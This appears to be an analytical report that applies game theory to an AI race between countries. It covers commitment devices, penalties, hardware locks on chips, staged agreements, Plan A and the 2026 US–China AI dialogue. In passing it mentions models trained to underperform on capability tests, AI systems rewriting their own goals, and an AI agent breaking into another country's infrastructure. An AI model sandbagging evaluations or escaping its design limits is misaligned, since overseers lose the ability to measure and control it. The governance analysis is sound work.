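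| Prisoner's dilemma | Each advances even if certain that its rival will pause | Enforcement, or a commitment that changes the payoffs |
| One-sided race | The leader pauses and the follower races | A penalty or reward that changes the follower's choice |
| Race that both players prefer | Racing pays both players more than joint restraint | Outside regulation or faster safety progress |

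## Adding a commitment that binds

Players in a prisoner's dilemma can sometimes change the game by giving up some of their later options in advance or lowering their payoffs from those options. Adding such a commitment to the game in Gan's table creates an earlier stage, in which one or both countries commit. They then choose between advancing and pausing, with the options and payoffs the commitments leave them. Backward induction shows which commitment each country would want to make.

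In *A commitment folk theorem* (2010), Kalai, Kalai and colleagues trace the idea to the economist Thomas Schelling, who observed in the 1950s that a player can do better by giving up some of its freedom to choose. Their examples include an agent who acts under irreversible instructions and a shop that promises to match any competitor's price.

### Four commitments on the two-player table

Suppose country A makes itself unable to advance, whatever B does. B then gets 2.5 by pausing and 3.2 by advancing, so it advances and leaves A with 0.6. A would have had 1.0 in the race, so it has no reason to commit. The same commitment works in the trust dilemma where a lone advance carries a 35 percent risk. There B knows that A will pause and would get only 2.45 by advancing, so it pauses too.

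A conditional commitment does better in the prisoner's dilemma. If A binds itself to pause if B pauses and to advance if B advances, B gets 2.5 by pausing and 1.0 by advancing, so it pauses. The commitment combines a threat to advance with a promise to pause, and A needs binding only for the promise. If B has advanced, A will carry out the threat anyway, because it gets 1.0 by advancing and 0.6 by pausing. If B has paused, A would prefer to break its promise and take 3.2 instead of 2.5. The lecture notes *credible commitments* make the general point that a player loses something by making a threat that fails or a promise that succeeds. Here the promise succeeds, and A gives up the 0.7 it could have gained by cheating.

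B does not have to be certain that A will keep its promise. If *r* is the probability that A keeps it, pausing gives B 2.5*r* + 0.6(1 − *r*), while advancing gives 1.0. B should pause if *r* is above 21 percent (own arithmetic). But A must be able to see whether B has paused before A moves, and B must not be able to restart afterwards.

The countries could also arrange a penalty for advancing. If the penalty is certain and above 0.7, advancing alone is worth less than the 2.5 a country gets when both pause. A penalty of 0.4 is enough to make pausing better against a rival that advances, so any certain penalty above 0.7 makes pausing dominant. If violations are detected only with probability *p*, the penalty must exceed 0.7/*p*, which is 1.4 when *p* is 0.5 and 7 when *p* is 0.1. This assumes that a violator keeps its gains even when caught and that its rival keeps pausing.

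| Commitment | Rival pauses: payoff from pausing or advancing | Rival advances: payoff from pausing or advancing | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| A always pauses (B's payoffs) | 2.5 or 3.2 | cannot happen | B advances, A gets 0.6 |
| A does what B does (B's payoffs) | B's pause gives 2.5 | B's advance gives 1.0 | Both pause |
| Certain penalty of 1 | 2.5 or 2.2 | 0.6 or 0.0 | Both pause |
| Penalty of 1, caught half the time | 2.5 or 2.7 | 0.6 or 0.5 | One advances, the other pauses |

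In the last row (own arithmetic, like the rest of the table), an expected penalty between 0.4 and 0.7 is too small to stop a country from breaking out alone but large enough to stop its rival from following. The rival then gets 0.6, less than it would have had without any penalty.

A penalty is also weaker if it lapses once the other side has broken the agreement. The best reply to an advance is then once more to advance, and the game becomes a trust dilemma. If the penalty is 1 and otherwise certain to apply, a country needs to be 57 percent confident that its rival will comply before it complies itself. With a penalty of 2, it needs to be 24 percent confident (own arithmetic).

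### Commitments that refer to each other

When both countries make their pause conditional, their promises may not determine a single outcome. If each promises to do whatever the other does, they can keep their promises by both pausing or by both racing. Other pairs of promises can't both be kept. Kalai and colleagues imagine two shops that each advertise a price of $500 and promise to undercut any competitor by $50, but no pair of prices would make both advertisements true.

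One solution is to make each commitment depend on the other player's commitment instead of its action. In Tennenholtz (2004), *Program equilibrium*, players submit computer programs that can read one another before they act. Oesterheld (2018), *Robust program equilibrium*, explains the central example, a program that cooperates if its opponent is an exact copy and defects otherwise. If both countries submit this program in Gan's game, both pause. If only one submits it, that country advances and the other can get at most 1.0.

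This is fragile because the copy must be exact. Two countries could submit programs that behave identically and still race because the wording differed. In *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria*, Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer call such equilibria very brittle and study programs that run the opponent's program and respond to what it does. Such a program treats two opponents that act alike the same way. The idea also applies outside software. In *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs*, Critch, Dennis and Russell (2022) point out that one company can read another's bylaws.

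Kalai and colleagues explain their version with lawyers. Each side in a dispute can hire a tough lawyer, who is always aggressive, hire a flexible one, who cooperates only with another flexible lawyer, or act without a lawyer. With Gan's payoffs, each side gets 2.5 if both hire flexible lawyers. Hiring a flexible lawyer never leaves a side worse off than another choice would, because that lawyer is aggressive towards everyone except another flexible lawyer, even a side that cooperates unconditionally. It is also an equilibrium for both sides to hire tough lawyers, since neither gains by switching alone.

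The theorem that gives the paper its name covers all finite two-player games. A suitable set of commitment devices has an equilibrium for every combination of payoffs that the players could reach together, as long as each player gets at least what it could secure against a hostile opponent. In Gan's table that minimum is 1.0. A joint pause, the race, and a lottery in which A advances alone with probability 79 percent and both pause otherwise all meet this condition. The lottery gives A about 3.05 and B 1.0 (own arithmetic). Commitment devices can therefore enforce the terms, but they do not determine which terms the countries will choose. Kalai and colleagues expect players to settle this by talking before they sign the same contract.

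The players can run a lottery without an outsider. For a fair coin toss, each can submit a sealed number, 1 or 2, under a contract whose terms depend on whether the numbers match. If either player picks at random, the chance of a match is one half, whatever the other submits.

The result also extends to more players if those who punish a deviator can coordinate. If a pact in the three-player table takes effect only when all three countries sign, a country that refuses gets the race payoff of 0.6 instead of 1.9. The countries must still be able to see one another's commitments. According to Kalai and colleagues, some economists have argued that a player cannot change the outcome by giving an agent secret instructions, while others found that it can under a stricter definition of equilibrium.

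### Restricting oneself and paying the other

Even if countries cannot build devices that respond to each other, they could still simultaneously choose which of their own moves to give up. *Bilateral Commitment* (Bade, Haeringer and Renou, 2006) studies two players who can permanently rule out part of their range of actions and then choose freely from what remains. A firm that limits its production capacity makes this kind of commitment, as does a general who burns a bridge behind his own troops.

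A binding commitment achieves nothing in Gan's table. A country that can still advance will do so whatever its rival has given up, so neither gains by binding itself. Limiting oneself helps only if the other side responds to the limit. Suppose two developers each choose a pace between 0 and 1. Each one's best pace is 0.4 plus half its rival's pace, and its loss is its squared distance from that best pace plus 0.45 times its rival's pace. Without commitments, both settle at 0.8 and lose 0.36. If one binds itself to 0.6, the other slows to 0.7. The developer that committed loses 0.34 and its rival loses 0.27, so each would prefer that the other commit. If both stopped, each would lose 0.16 (own arithmetic).

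Bade and colleagues find the same shortfall in general. Self-restriction supports many outcomes, but almost all are inefficient, meaning that another outcome would be better for both players. Letting players restrict themselves in several steps does not add to the possible outcomes. The published version, Bade, Haeringer and Renou (2009), *Bilateral commitment*, adds that in some games such commitments still give both players more than any equilibrium without them. *Commitment games* (Renou, 2009) shows that the power to commit can lead to efficient outcomes in a prisoner's dilemma repeated a fixed number of times.

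Another possible commitment is a binding offer to pay other players depending on what everyone does. Jackson and Wilkie (2000) study such offers in *Endogenous Games and Mechanisms* and find that the outcome is not always efficient, even if contracts cost nothing and no player has private information.

Gan's table shows how this can happen. Suppose each country promises to pay the other slightly more than 0.7 for pausing. Pausing becomes dominant, and the payments cancel out. But A can do better by replacing its promise with three others: to return whatever B pays it, to pay B a ruinous sum if A itself pauses, and to pay B slightly more than 0.4 if B pauses while A advances. A is then certain to advance, B does better by pausing for the payment than by racing, and A gets almost 2.8. B could make the same promises to A. A joint pause gives the two countries 5.0 in total, so at least one of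 them gets no more than 2.5 and would gain by switching to these promises. So no equilibrium in binding offers guarantees a joint pause (own arithmetic).

With three or more players, every efficient outcome can be reached in some equilibrium. One reason is that A can return B's money at no net cost, but it cannot return what C has promised to pay B, and A would have to spend its own money to outbid C. Two countries can avoid the problem with a contract that takes effect only if both sign it and that binds each to advance if the other refuses. A could not then pay B to hold back, because B would already be committed to advancing.

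| Source | What the players must be able to see | What makes the commitment hold | Joint pause in Gan's table |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tennenholtz | Each other's programs | A computer runs the programs as submitted | Possible |
| Kalai and colleagues | Each other's devices | The device makes the move | Possible |
| Bade and colleagues | Which options each has given up | Going back is impossible or too costly | Not possible |
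| Jackson and Wilkie | The offers and the moves | Promised payments are binding | Not guaranteed with two players |

### When a country hides what it wants

All of these models assume that the players know each other's payoffs. Suppose instead that B might value strategic control at 8 rather than 4, and that only B knows which. At 8, B gets 4.3 from a joint pause, 2.2 from a race and 6.4 from advancing alone, so it gains 2.1 by cheating. A penalty of 1, imposed with certainty, would deter a B that values control at 4 but not one that values it at 8, so penalties have to match the largest gain from cheating that a rival might be hiding. A conditional commitment by A would work with both types, because it only requires that B prefer joint restraint to a race, and both do (own arithmetic).

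Conditional commitments have a different limit when the best terms depend on a player's private information. *A folk theorem for Bayesian games with commitment* (2013) extends the result for commitment devices to such games, but only for payoffs that are incentive compatible, meaning that no player can gain by pretending to be a different type. Some efficient agreements do not meet this condition.

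If players can prove what they know, they can sometimes drop the requirement, but the proof may also reveal something they want to hide. *Commitment games with conditional information revelation* (DiGiovanni and Clifton, 2022) gives an example in which two countries are close to war over territory, and the first does not know how strong the second's army is. If the second country is strong, it would like inspectors to confirm this so that it can get better terms. But the inspectors would also discover which of two places is its weak point. Without that knowledge, the first country would not risk a surprise attack, because it would lose more by choosing the wrong place than it would gain by choosing the right one. The second country therefore keeps the inspectors out, and the two may go to war even though proof was available.

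DiGiovanni and Clifton solve this by making disclosure conditional too. A country reveals its secrets only if the other's commitment device already binds it not to exploit them. If the other country has any other device, it learns nothing and is punished. This restores every efficient outcome, but each side must be able to inspect the other's commitment and rely on it before disclosing anything. DiGiovanni and Clifton say that current systems cannot do this, and they present the result as an upper bound on cooperation.

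### Voluntary safety commitments in an AI race

In *Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development*, Han, Lenaerts and colleagues (2022) ask whether developers should be free to stay out of an agreement. In their model, two developers race over about 100 rounds for a prize of 10,000 and share a market income of 4 per round. Safe development costs 1 per round and moves at speed 1. Unsafe development costs nothing and, in the main examples, moves at speed 1.5, but an unsafe winner loses everything with probability *R*.

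Two safe developers get an average of 51 each per round, and two unsafe ones get 77 × (1 − *R*) each (calculated here from the paper's values). When *R* is below about one third, both do better by taking risks. When it is above about 78 percent, safe conduct spreads without help. Between these two values, the developers would do better if both were safe, but risk-taking still spreads.

It spreads by imitation. Evolutionary game theory does not assume that players calculate an equilibrium. In this model, 100 developers meet in pairs, tend to copy those who earn more, and occasionally try something new. Han and colleagues then calculate how much of the time the population spends on each of five strategies:

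- Commit to safety, act safely with a committed partner and unsafely with anyone else, and never punish.
- Do the same, but punish a partner who breaks the commitment.
- Commit to safety and act unsafely anyway.
- Refuse to commit and act unsafely.
- Refuse to commit and always act safely.

Punishment slows both the violator and the developer that punishes it. With the main setting, a violator slows from 1.5 to 0.5, half the speed of a safe developer. Nobody punishes a developer that refused to commit.

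At low risk, most developers refuse to commit and act unsafely. In the lower part of the middle range of risk, developers that commit and punish become dominant, and at higher risk, unconditionally safe developers take over. Committed developers succeed because they act safely only with each other, so an unsafe outsider gains nothing at their expense. They behave much like the flexible lawyers of Kalai and colleagues, with a penalty added for a lawyer who lies.

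Han and colleagues compare voluntary commitment with a rule that punishes all unsafe conduct, promised against or not. If punishing slows the punisher only a little and the punished developer a lot, the blanket rule also suppresses risk-taking at low risk, where both developers would have gained from it. If punishing slows both equally, the blanket rule leaves a great deal of unsafe development in the middle range of risk. Voluntary commitment reduces it, though some developers then commit and cheat. The pattern is similar when an outside institution does the punishing instead of the other developer, and a weaker sanction is less effective in the middle range.

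The model also deducts an amount from payoffs in every round for arranging a commitment. At a risk of 60 percent, a committed pair still does better than an unsafe pair if the deduction is below about 20 per round. At 35 percent, the limit is below 1 (own arithmetic). Near the lower end of the middle risk range, the deduction for voluntary agreements therefore has to be very small.

The case for letting developers opt out depends on who bears the harm. In this model, a disaster destroys only the risk-taker's own benefits. If it also harmed outsiders by as much as the whole prize is worth, unsafe development would be worthwhile only below a risk of about 17 percent, instead of 33 percent (own arithmetic). In Gan's game, a catastrophe also hits the country that paused, so an agreement has to remove the right to race without penalty. The case also depends on regulators not knowing the risk,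 because a regulator that knew it could apply sanctions only where they were useful. Han and colleagues reply that this knowledge is unlikely to exist early in a technology's life, and that by the time it does, regulation may be too late. However, their model assumes that developers always find out when a partner has cheated.

### What could bind

Within one country, law can make commitments binding, because courts can enforce contracts between companies and the government can fine violators. But to a foreign rival, a law that stops every domestic company from advancing is an unconditional pause, which leaves the country with 0.6 in Gan's table. To protect the country, the law would have to lapse if the rival advanced. Bade and colleagues note that international bodies often lack the power to punish states, so a treaty between states has to be self-enforcing.

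Deposits could replace a court. Each country would place assets with a third party that both trusted and lose them if it advanced. A deposit also works better than a later fine of the same size. If money is worthless after a catastrophe, a violator expects to escape a fine in the 20 percent of cases where its own advance ends in disaster, so the fine must exceed 0.875 to deter it. A deposit must exceed only 0.78, because the country has already handed it over (own arithmetic). But 0.78 is about a fifth of the value that Gan assigns to complete strategic control, and it is hard to imagine a government giving up assets on that scale.

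Hardware could make some moves physically difficult. In *Part III* of a study for the British research agency ARIA, Aarne and Petrie (2025) describe flexible hardware-enabled guarantees, or flexHEGs. An extra processor on an AI chip would let the chip's owner prove what the chip had done and guarantee what it would do. They distinguish agreements based on verification from agreements based on rulesets, in which the hardware applies the agreed rules.

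In the two-player table, blocking an advance requires a smaller penalty than detecting it afterwards. If inspectors detect an advance with probability *p*, but too late to undo it, the penalty must exceed 0.7/*p* to deter it. If hardware instead blocks the advance with the same probability, a failed attempt gains nothing, so the penalty only has to exceed 0.7(1 − *p*)/*p* (own arithmetic).

| Chance of catching or blocking an advance | Penalty needed if caught too late | Penalty needed if blocked |
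|---|---|---|
| 10% | 7.0 | 6.3 |
| 50% | 1.4 | 0.7 |
| 90% | 0.78 | 0.08 |
| 99% | 0.71 | 0.01 |

Reliable hardware almost removes the need for penalties, but unreliable hardware is hardly better than inspection. Without any penalty, a country would try to get past even a lock that worked 99 times out of 100, because it would lose nothing by failing.

Aarne and Petrie list several ways around such a lock. A country could tamper with the chips, corrupt the factory that makes the guarantee processors, or stockpile ordinary chips without them. They suggest that inspectors examine a random sample of finished devices, perhaps one in a thousand, which would give a 63 percent chance of finding at least one chip from a compromised batch of 1,000. For a batch of 100, the chance falls to about 10 percent (my calculation). Secretly training a large model would take many compromised chips, but stealing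 a trained model might take only one compromised device.

The design also has to satisfy countries that expect each other to cheat. Aarne and Petrie propose an open international design process in which participants justify every choice, to make hidden weaknesses harder to insert. Alternatively, two blocs could each build a processor to the same specification, and the device would shut down if the two processors' outputs differed. Each bloc might also build the tamper-proof casing for the other's chips, which would give it good reason to make the casing strong. Any such lock has to apply to both sides, because a country that locked only its own chips would again have paused unconditionally.

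Voluntary pledges are much weaker than any of these devices. When leaders of rival AI companies voiced support for a slowdown in September 2026, their statements alone removed no options and attached no penalty to racing. A company that writes a pause into its own policy goes further, but if it can amend the policy, the pledge binds only as long as the company would lose more than it gained by breaking it. Customers, staff or regulators might penalize a breach. If the pledge applies regardless of what rivals do, pressure to drop it grows once a rival races ahead.

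Promises to admit outside evaluators raise the chance that others learn of an advance. In a prisoner's dilemma, however, that deters nobody unless the other companies have made their own restraint depend on what the evaluators find. Similarly, a voluntary accord between companies and a government deters nobody until someone attaches a sanction to it.

Plan A, a proposal by the AI Futures Project, which writes scenarios of AI development, comes closer to a conditional commitment. As Gan summarises it, the United States and China would agree in 2029 to avoid a race to superintelligence, pause frontier development in 2035 and restart in 2040. During the pause, each would declare its computing power, inspectors would count chips and audit data centres, and developers would train models only in audited clusters. Such a pause can work without a court or fines if each country resumes development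 when it catches the other advancing. That threat is credible with Gan's payoffs, but it deters a secret advance only if the other country can detect the advance in time to respond.

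## Splitting an agreement into stages

Rivals without a court, deposits or locked chips can still make a promise safer by carrying it out in stages. In *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), Thomas Schelling imagined two parties who would each give a million dollars to the Red Cross if the other did the same. Whoever pays second is tempted to keep the money, so neither wants to pay first. If they divide the sum into many small payments, each can test the other while risking only a small amount, and stop at the first missed payment. Each also has a reason to continue, because the other will stop paying if they miss a payment.

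Splitting an agreement into stages works only if each party notices a missed payment before making its next one. The remaining payments must also be worth more to each party than what it could save by cheating now, which is hard to ensure near the end.

### Ten small agreements instead of one

In Gan's two-player table, joint restraint gives each country 1.5 more than a race does, and a country that cheats gains a further 0.7. Suppose the countries divide both amounts equally over *N* stages, check each stage before starting the next, and race permanently after any breach. With ten stages, joint restraint gives each country 0.15 per stage, and cheating in a stage gains a further 0.07. All figures for this example are this report's own arithmetic.

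If both countries know that the tenth stage is the last, a country gains 0.07 by cheating in it and loses nothing later, so both advance. Neither country is then rewarded in the tenth stage for complying in the ninth, so both advance in the ninth as well. The same reasoning applies to every earlier stage, so the agreement never starts, however small the stages are.

An uncertain end can prevent this unravelling. Let *q* be the probability that another stage follows the current one. Complying for as long as the agreement lasts is worth (1.5/*N*) / (1 − *q*) more than racing, while cheating now is worth 2.2/*N* more, the stage's gain plus the temptation. Complying is at least as good when

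*q* ≥ 0.7/2.2 ≈ 32 percent.

*N* cancels out, so the size of the stages doesn't affect the threshold. It does affect how much a country loses if its rival betrays it. A country that pauses while its rival advances gets 0.4 less than it would in a race, and splitting the stakes into smaller stages reduces that loss in proportion.

| Share of the stakes in each stage | Gain per stage | Temptation per stage | Victim's loss from one betrayal | Lowest workable *q* |
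|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 1.50 | 0.70 | 0.40 | 32% |
| One fifth | 0.30 | 0.14 | 0.08 | 32% |
| One tenth | 0.15 | 0.07 | 0.04 | 32% |

An agreement can pass this test and still produce little gain. When *q* is 32 percent, the agreement lasts about one and a half stages on average, so if each stage holds a tenth of the stakes, the expected gain is only 0.22. With stages of that size, *q* has to be 90 percent for the expected gain to reach the full 1.5.

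The unravelling argument also assumes that each country is certain the other will reason backwards from the end. *Rational Cooperation in the Finitely Repeated Prisoners' Dilemma* (Kreps, Milgrom and colleagues, 1982) shows that a small chance of facing a player who cooperates as long as the other does can sustain cooperation until close to the end, because selfish players then have a reason to imitate that behaviour.

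A modest penalty can also deter cheating in the last stage. Without stages, a penalty that is certain to be imposed must exceed 0.7 to deter cheating. With ten equal stages, a penalty just above 0.07 makes pausing the better choice in the tenth stage, so players in earlier stages have future cooperation to lose if they cheat. Somebody still has to enforce the penalty, but it can be a tenth of the size.

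### Steps that cannot be undone

The example assumes that the countries gain from each stage as they complete it, but many joint projects produce gains only at the end. In *Joint Projects without Commitment* (Admati and Perry, 1991), two partners take turns contributing to a project that is worthless until they finish it. They cannot recover earlier contributions, so each cares only about the remaining cost and would like the other to pay it. If every unit of progress costs the same, they finish the project only if one of them would have paid for all of it alone. Two partners who each value a project at 10 would therefore not complete one that costs 12, although they would gain 8 between them. Pledges that are due only on completion avoid the problem, because a partner then loses nothing if the other stops.

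Marx and Matthews (2000) are more optimistic in *Dynamic Voluntary Contribution to a Public Project*. In their model, contributors can pay in any period, benefit from partial progress, and stop paying if the total falls behind schedule. Patient contributors can then complete projects that they would not have funded in a single round. But they can finish by a definite date only if completion itself brings an extra benefit. Without that benefit, whoever made the final payment would pay more than they gained from it, so payments keep shrinking and the project approaches completion without reaching it.

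Lockwood and Thomas (2002) find a similar pattern in *Gradualism and Irreversibility*, where two players can raise their level of cooperation but never lower it. If one player cheats, the other cannot take back what it has given and can only refuse to go further. Each step must leave enough future cooperation for the threat of that refusal to deter cheating, so cooperation rises gradually. When payoffs change smoothly with the level of cooperation, cooperation levels off below the best joint outcome, though the shortfall shrinks as the players become more patient.

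With Gan's numbers, each step must be at least 32 percent as large as the one before if the sequence never ends, the countries value later gains as much as present ones, and the only punishment is to stop. The fastest workable sequence completes 68 percent of the agreement in the first step, 22 percent in the second, 7 percent in the third and 2 percent in the fourth (own arithmetic). These four steps complete 99 percent of the agreement, but the countries must still expect a fifth.

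### When one stage carries the whole temptation

AI development may include a step that the parties cannot divide, such as training the first system that gives its owner a decisive advantage. Suppose one of the ten stages carries the entire temptation of 0.7, while the gains from restraint remain evenly spread. Nobody gains by cheating in the other nine stages, so even a known last stage is safe if it is one of them. In the decisive stage, a country compares 0.7 with the gains still ahead and complies only if at least 47 percent (0.7/1.5) of the total gains remain.

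The decisive stage can then be no later than the fifth, which leaves 0.75 ahead, because the sixth leaves only 0.60. If each later stage has only a 90 percent chance of following the one before, the decisive stage must come no later than the third. An agreement that puts all the easy steps first and the decisive one last fails this test, however well the parties have behaved until then.

The limit also moves earlier if the gains come early, and Gan's simulations suggest that they might. In these simulations, the probability of catastrophe is 80 percent when both countries race. A mutual pause with continued safety research lowers it to 27 percent after 12 months, 7 percent after 24, 2.3 percent after 36 and 1.5 percent after 48. The first year therefore achieves about two thirds of the risk reduction of a four-year pause and leaves only 32 percent for the remaining three years (own arithmetic).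 If risk reduction were the only gain from the pause, a country offered the whole temptation at the end of the first year would take it.

Those figures depend on the strong assumption that the first country to complete the transition to the most advanced AI ends the danger from both programmes. If both programmes instead run to completion, a 24-month pause leaves the risk at 79 percent. Gan also did not derive the 1.5 in the payoff table from these simulations. Still, the simulations show how periods of the same length can bring very different gains.

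### Starting small with an unknown partner

So far the countries have known each other's payoffs. If they don't, the early stages can also help them learn what kind of partner they have. *Starting Small and Commitment* (Watson, 2002) studies two partners, each of whom may or may not want lasting cooperation. If the stakes start low enough and rise slowly enough, two partners who both want cooperation can achieve it, however much they distrust each other at first. Partners who intend to cheat tend to do so early, when the damage is small, and trust grows between partners who keep cooperating.

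The stakes must rise slowly because a cheater may otherwise wait for a bigger prize. Suppose there is a 20 percent chance that the agreement ends before the next stage. A country that gets nothing from restraint and only wants to choose the best moment to cheat will then cheat immediately if the stakes rise by less than 25 percent per stage. Going from 1 percent of the full stakes to 100 percent at that pace takes 21 increases, or more than five years if each stage lasts three months (own arithmetic). Countries with less time must start with higher stakes or accept more risk from hidden cheaters.

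Once the early stages have gone well, the partners may want to speed up. But a cheater who expects this has a reason to behave well at the start. *Starting Small and Renegotiation* (Watson, 1999) models partners who can revise their plans together as they learn about each other, and finds that they still start small.

Political scientists have approached the problem through reassurance. During the Cold War, the psychologist Charles Osgood proposed in *An Alternative to War or Surrender* (1962) that one side should announce a series of modest unilateral concessions, carry them out on schedule and invite the other to respond. The side making the concessions would continue for a while even without a reply, but would always keep its ability to defend itself. In *Trust, Reassurance, and Cooperation*, Andrew Kydd (2000) argues that such a gesture should change the other side's mind only if it involves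 enough sacrifice or risk that a state planning to exploit its rival would not make it, but a state that wants cooperation still would. A gesture that involves very little of either is weak evidence of a state's intentions, because both kinds of state could make it.

The two requirements can conflict. Suppose an agreement has two steps, and a country with Gan's payoffs plans to cheat in one of them. It benefits from joint restraint while it waits, so it will cheat in the first step only if that step contains at least 76 percent of the stakes (own arithmetic). If the first step is smaller, the country will comply and then cheat in the second. A small first step therefore limits the damage a bad partner can do, but it exposes only bad partners who gain little by waiting.

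The kind of concession a country makes can matter more than its size. In Gan's table, a country that wins its rival's trust gets 2.5 if it then pauses and 3.2 if it then cheats. A cheater could therefore give up more than an honest country to win the same trust, so a large donation to a joint fund would not distinguish the two. Handing over equipment needed for a secret advance would be more convincing, because a cheater would lose something that an honest country does not intend to use.

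### Order, triggers and steps that can be reversed

These results suggest that an agreement should begin with observation and add restraints later. Countries can declare computing facilities and practise inspections before anyone gives up an important advantage, and they need working checks to detect breaches in later stages. The step involving a decisive capability should then come while much of the agreement's value is still to come.

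If the technology forces a late decisive step, the parties can hold back other benefits until after it. In the ten-stage example, a decisive step in the eighth stage leaves gains of only 0.30, so another benefit worth at least 0.40 would have to follow compliance, such as the return of a deposit or access to withheld technology. A promise is not enough, because the party making it would have reason to keep the benefit once the dangerous step had passed. Either a third party has to hold the benefit, or the parties have to exchange benefits in instalments too.

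The parties must also decide whether a stage starts on a fixed date or when AI reaches a specified capability. Dates are easy to check, but a final date can start the unravelling, and dangerous capabilities may arrive before the scheduled restriction. A capability trigger follows the danger more closely. It also leaves the end uncertain, which helps prevent unravelling as long as another stage is likely. But a developer can delay a test or train a model to do badly on it, and even an honest developer may not notice that a model has crossed the threshold. Free Press Journal's *Chinese Leaders Reject Calls From Anthropic & OpenAI To Slow Down* reports that Xue Lan, who heads an AI governance institute at Tsinghua University, cautioned at a forum in Hong Kong that companies may not know in advance when a model will exceed the limits they set for it. A sensible combination would schedule inspections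 and reviews on regular dates and let capability results bring the next restriction forward but not postpone it.

Reversible restraint protects a country whose rival cheats, because a paused laboratory can resume work. That prospect also gives the rival something to lose by cheating. Destroyed chips or disclosed research methods cannot be recovered in the same way. Irreversible steps can still be useful when they reduce a country's ability to cheat, because they provide the reassurance that Kydd describes. It is better for the parties to take these steps simultaneously and in small amounts.

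A stage can hold without later stages if the parties can respond to cheating before it succeeds. In Gan's model, which treats each review date as a separate game, the prospect that the other country will resume development can be enough to deter cheating. In the staged example, the response comes only after the cheater has gained, so the deterrent has to come from the rest of the agreement.

### Plan A

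*AI 2040* (AI Futures Project, July 2026) sets out Plan A, in which an agreement in 2029 is followed by a pause in 2035. Gan describes the pause as a halt at the level of top human experts. The six years in between would give both sides time to test declarations and inspections while the stakes are lower. Agreeing first and pausing later is the right order, provided that both sides use those years to build the checks.

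The plan places its most demanding restraint late, when systems are powerful enough to make a secret advance very tempting. Whether 47 percent of the gains would still lie ahead depends on what happens after the restart in 2040. If the restart began an unrestrained race, the only gains left to protect would be those from the remaining years of the pause, and these would shrink each year. If joint limits continued after the restart, both countries would have more to lose. A treaty could therefore set the terms of the restart before the pause begins, instead of leaving them to be negotiated in 2040.

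The fixed restart date is less harmful than simple backward induction suggests. In Gan's calibration, a follower needs time to catch up with a paused leader. If the follower starts a secret advance shortly before the scheduled restart, the leader will be moving again before the follower can overtake it. The last months of the pause may therefore be safe even though the agreement has no later stage. The middle years are riskier, partly because growing computing power shortens the time available for a response.

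Plan A also combines a year with a capability level, which AI may reach earlier or later than that year. If AI reached the level of top human experts in 2032, waiting until 2035 would let development continue through the most dangerous range. If it had not reached that level by 2035, an automatic pause would begin before the danger meant to justify it. A capability trigger with regular reviews would handle both cases better, but only if the two countries had agreed on the tests well before either approached the threshold.

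### From laboratories to governments

Amodei's September 2026 essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, proposes outside evaluators inside AI companies, then coordination among companies on the pace of development, and finally cooperation between governments. Poe Zhao, a China technology analyst interviewed by The Indian Express, says the evaluators would have continuing access to training, and checkpoints would take effect when a model shows specified dangerous capabilities.

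In this order, evaluators can start work before anyone agrees to slow down, and companies can learn whether the checks are reliable before their restraint depends on them. The capability checkpoints also avoid a known final date. But the sequence still depends on turning the pledges about evaluators into conditional restraint.

Extending an agreement from companies to governments is harder. According to Zhao, the essay pairs slower development with measures to preserve the American lead, including a ban on chip sales to China, limits on using the outputs of American models to train other models, and protection against the theft of model weights. Under a permanent ban, China would lose nothing by leaving an agreement. In principle, the United States could instead grant access to chips in stages as China passed inspections.

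That benefit would also help a cheater. Gan calculates that a follower with as much computing power as the leader would catch up in 4.4 months instead of 12, so deterring it from cheating would take about 2.7 times as much monitoring. Chips are therefore a poor reward for an early stage. Access to computing capacity in jointly audited data centres would be safer because the host could withdraw it after a breach, although China would still benefit from research it had already completed there.

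According to Free Press Journal, a later essay by Amodei sets out five principles for legislation, including a speed limit on recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build their own successors with little human involvement. At the Hong Kong forum, Gao Wen, who sits on China's national AI advisory committee, rejected a general slowdown but accepted restrictions on systems that could go beyond their design limits or rewrite their own goals. The two differ widely on overall pace but are closer on restrictions triggered by specific capabilities. A joint stage based on such triggers may therefore be easier to agree on than one based on a schedule for slowing down.

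### The US–China dialogue as a possible first stage

The United States and China already have a possible first stage of an agreement. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Vice-Premier He Lifeng led the countries' first AI dialogue in September 2026. After Donald Trump and Xi Jinping met in Washington later that month, both governments announced a continuing dialogue and a channel for communicating about AI incidents. According to ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), the White House said the next exchange would take place "by November 2026", while China's State Council said "in November 2026".

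Bessent said on 10 November that he expected the two sides to share best practices for testing advanced models before release, according to Business Standard's *US, China must stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation, rivalry* (2026). Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November. The Taiwanese news site UDN reported in *中美人工智慧對話 登場* that the governments had confirmed the next AI dialogue for the 27th, and Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026) still described it on 24 November as planned for that month. But in December Free Press Journal, drawing on the South China Morning Post, called the status of both the dialogue and the incident channel unclear, and said Bessent and He did not appear to have held a follow-up meeting on the issue in Shenzhen. It is therefore uncertain whether the dialogue took place on the 27th.

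An incident channel is easy to sustain because both countries can benefit from it even while racing. If an AI agent from one country broke into the other's infrastructure, a quick explanation might keep the other country from responding as if the attack were deliberate. In The Indian Express' *US and China are unlikely to limit the development of increasingly capable AI systems*, Bharath Reddy of India's Takshashila Institution considers incident management the most feasible area for cooperation, followed by common safety standards, and thinks limits on capability are unlikely.

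For the same reason, using the channel would reveal little about whether either country would keep a promise that required a sacrifice. A government that plans to cheat on a later pause still wants to avoid an accidental conflict. In Shenzhen, George Chen of The Asia Group, a consultancy, suggested that the two countries might build trust by starting with something relatively easy, contrasting farm trade with AI, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*. If Kydd is right, success on easy matters should raise trust only slightly.

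Clear duties would make the channel more informative. The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks* quotes an investor who asks what counts as an incident and who will be at each end of the line. In *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, the Chinese commentary account 玉渊谭天 lists questions for the November talks that come close to a design for a real stage: which incidents a country must report, how soon, what information it must share, and what happens if it does not report them. Prompt reports of embarrassing failures would be more reassuring than routine messages, because a government with something to hide would have more to lose by sending them. Each side would still need an independent way to discover incidents the other had concealed.

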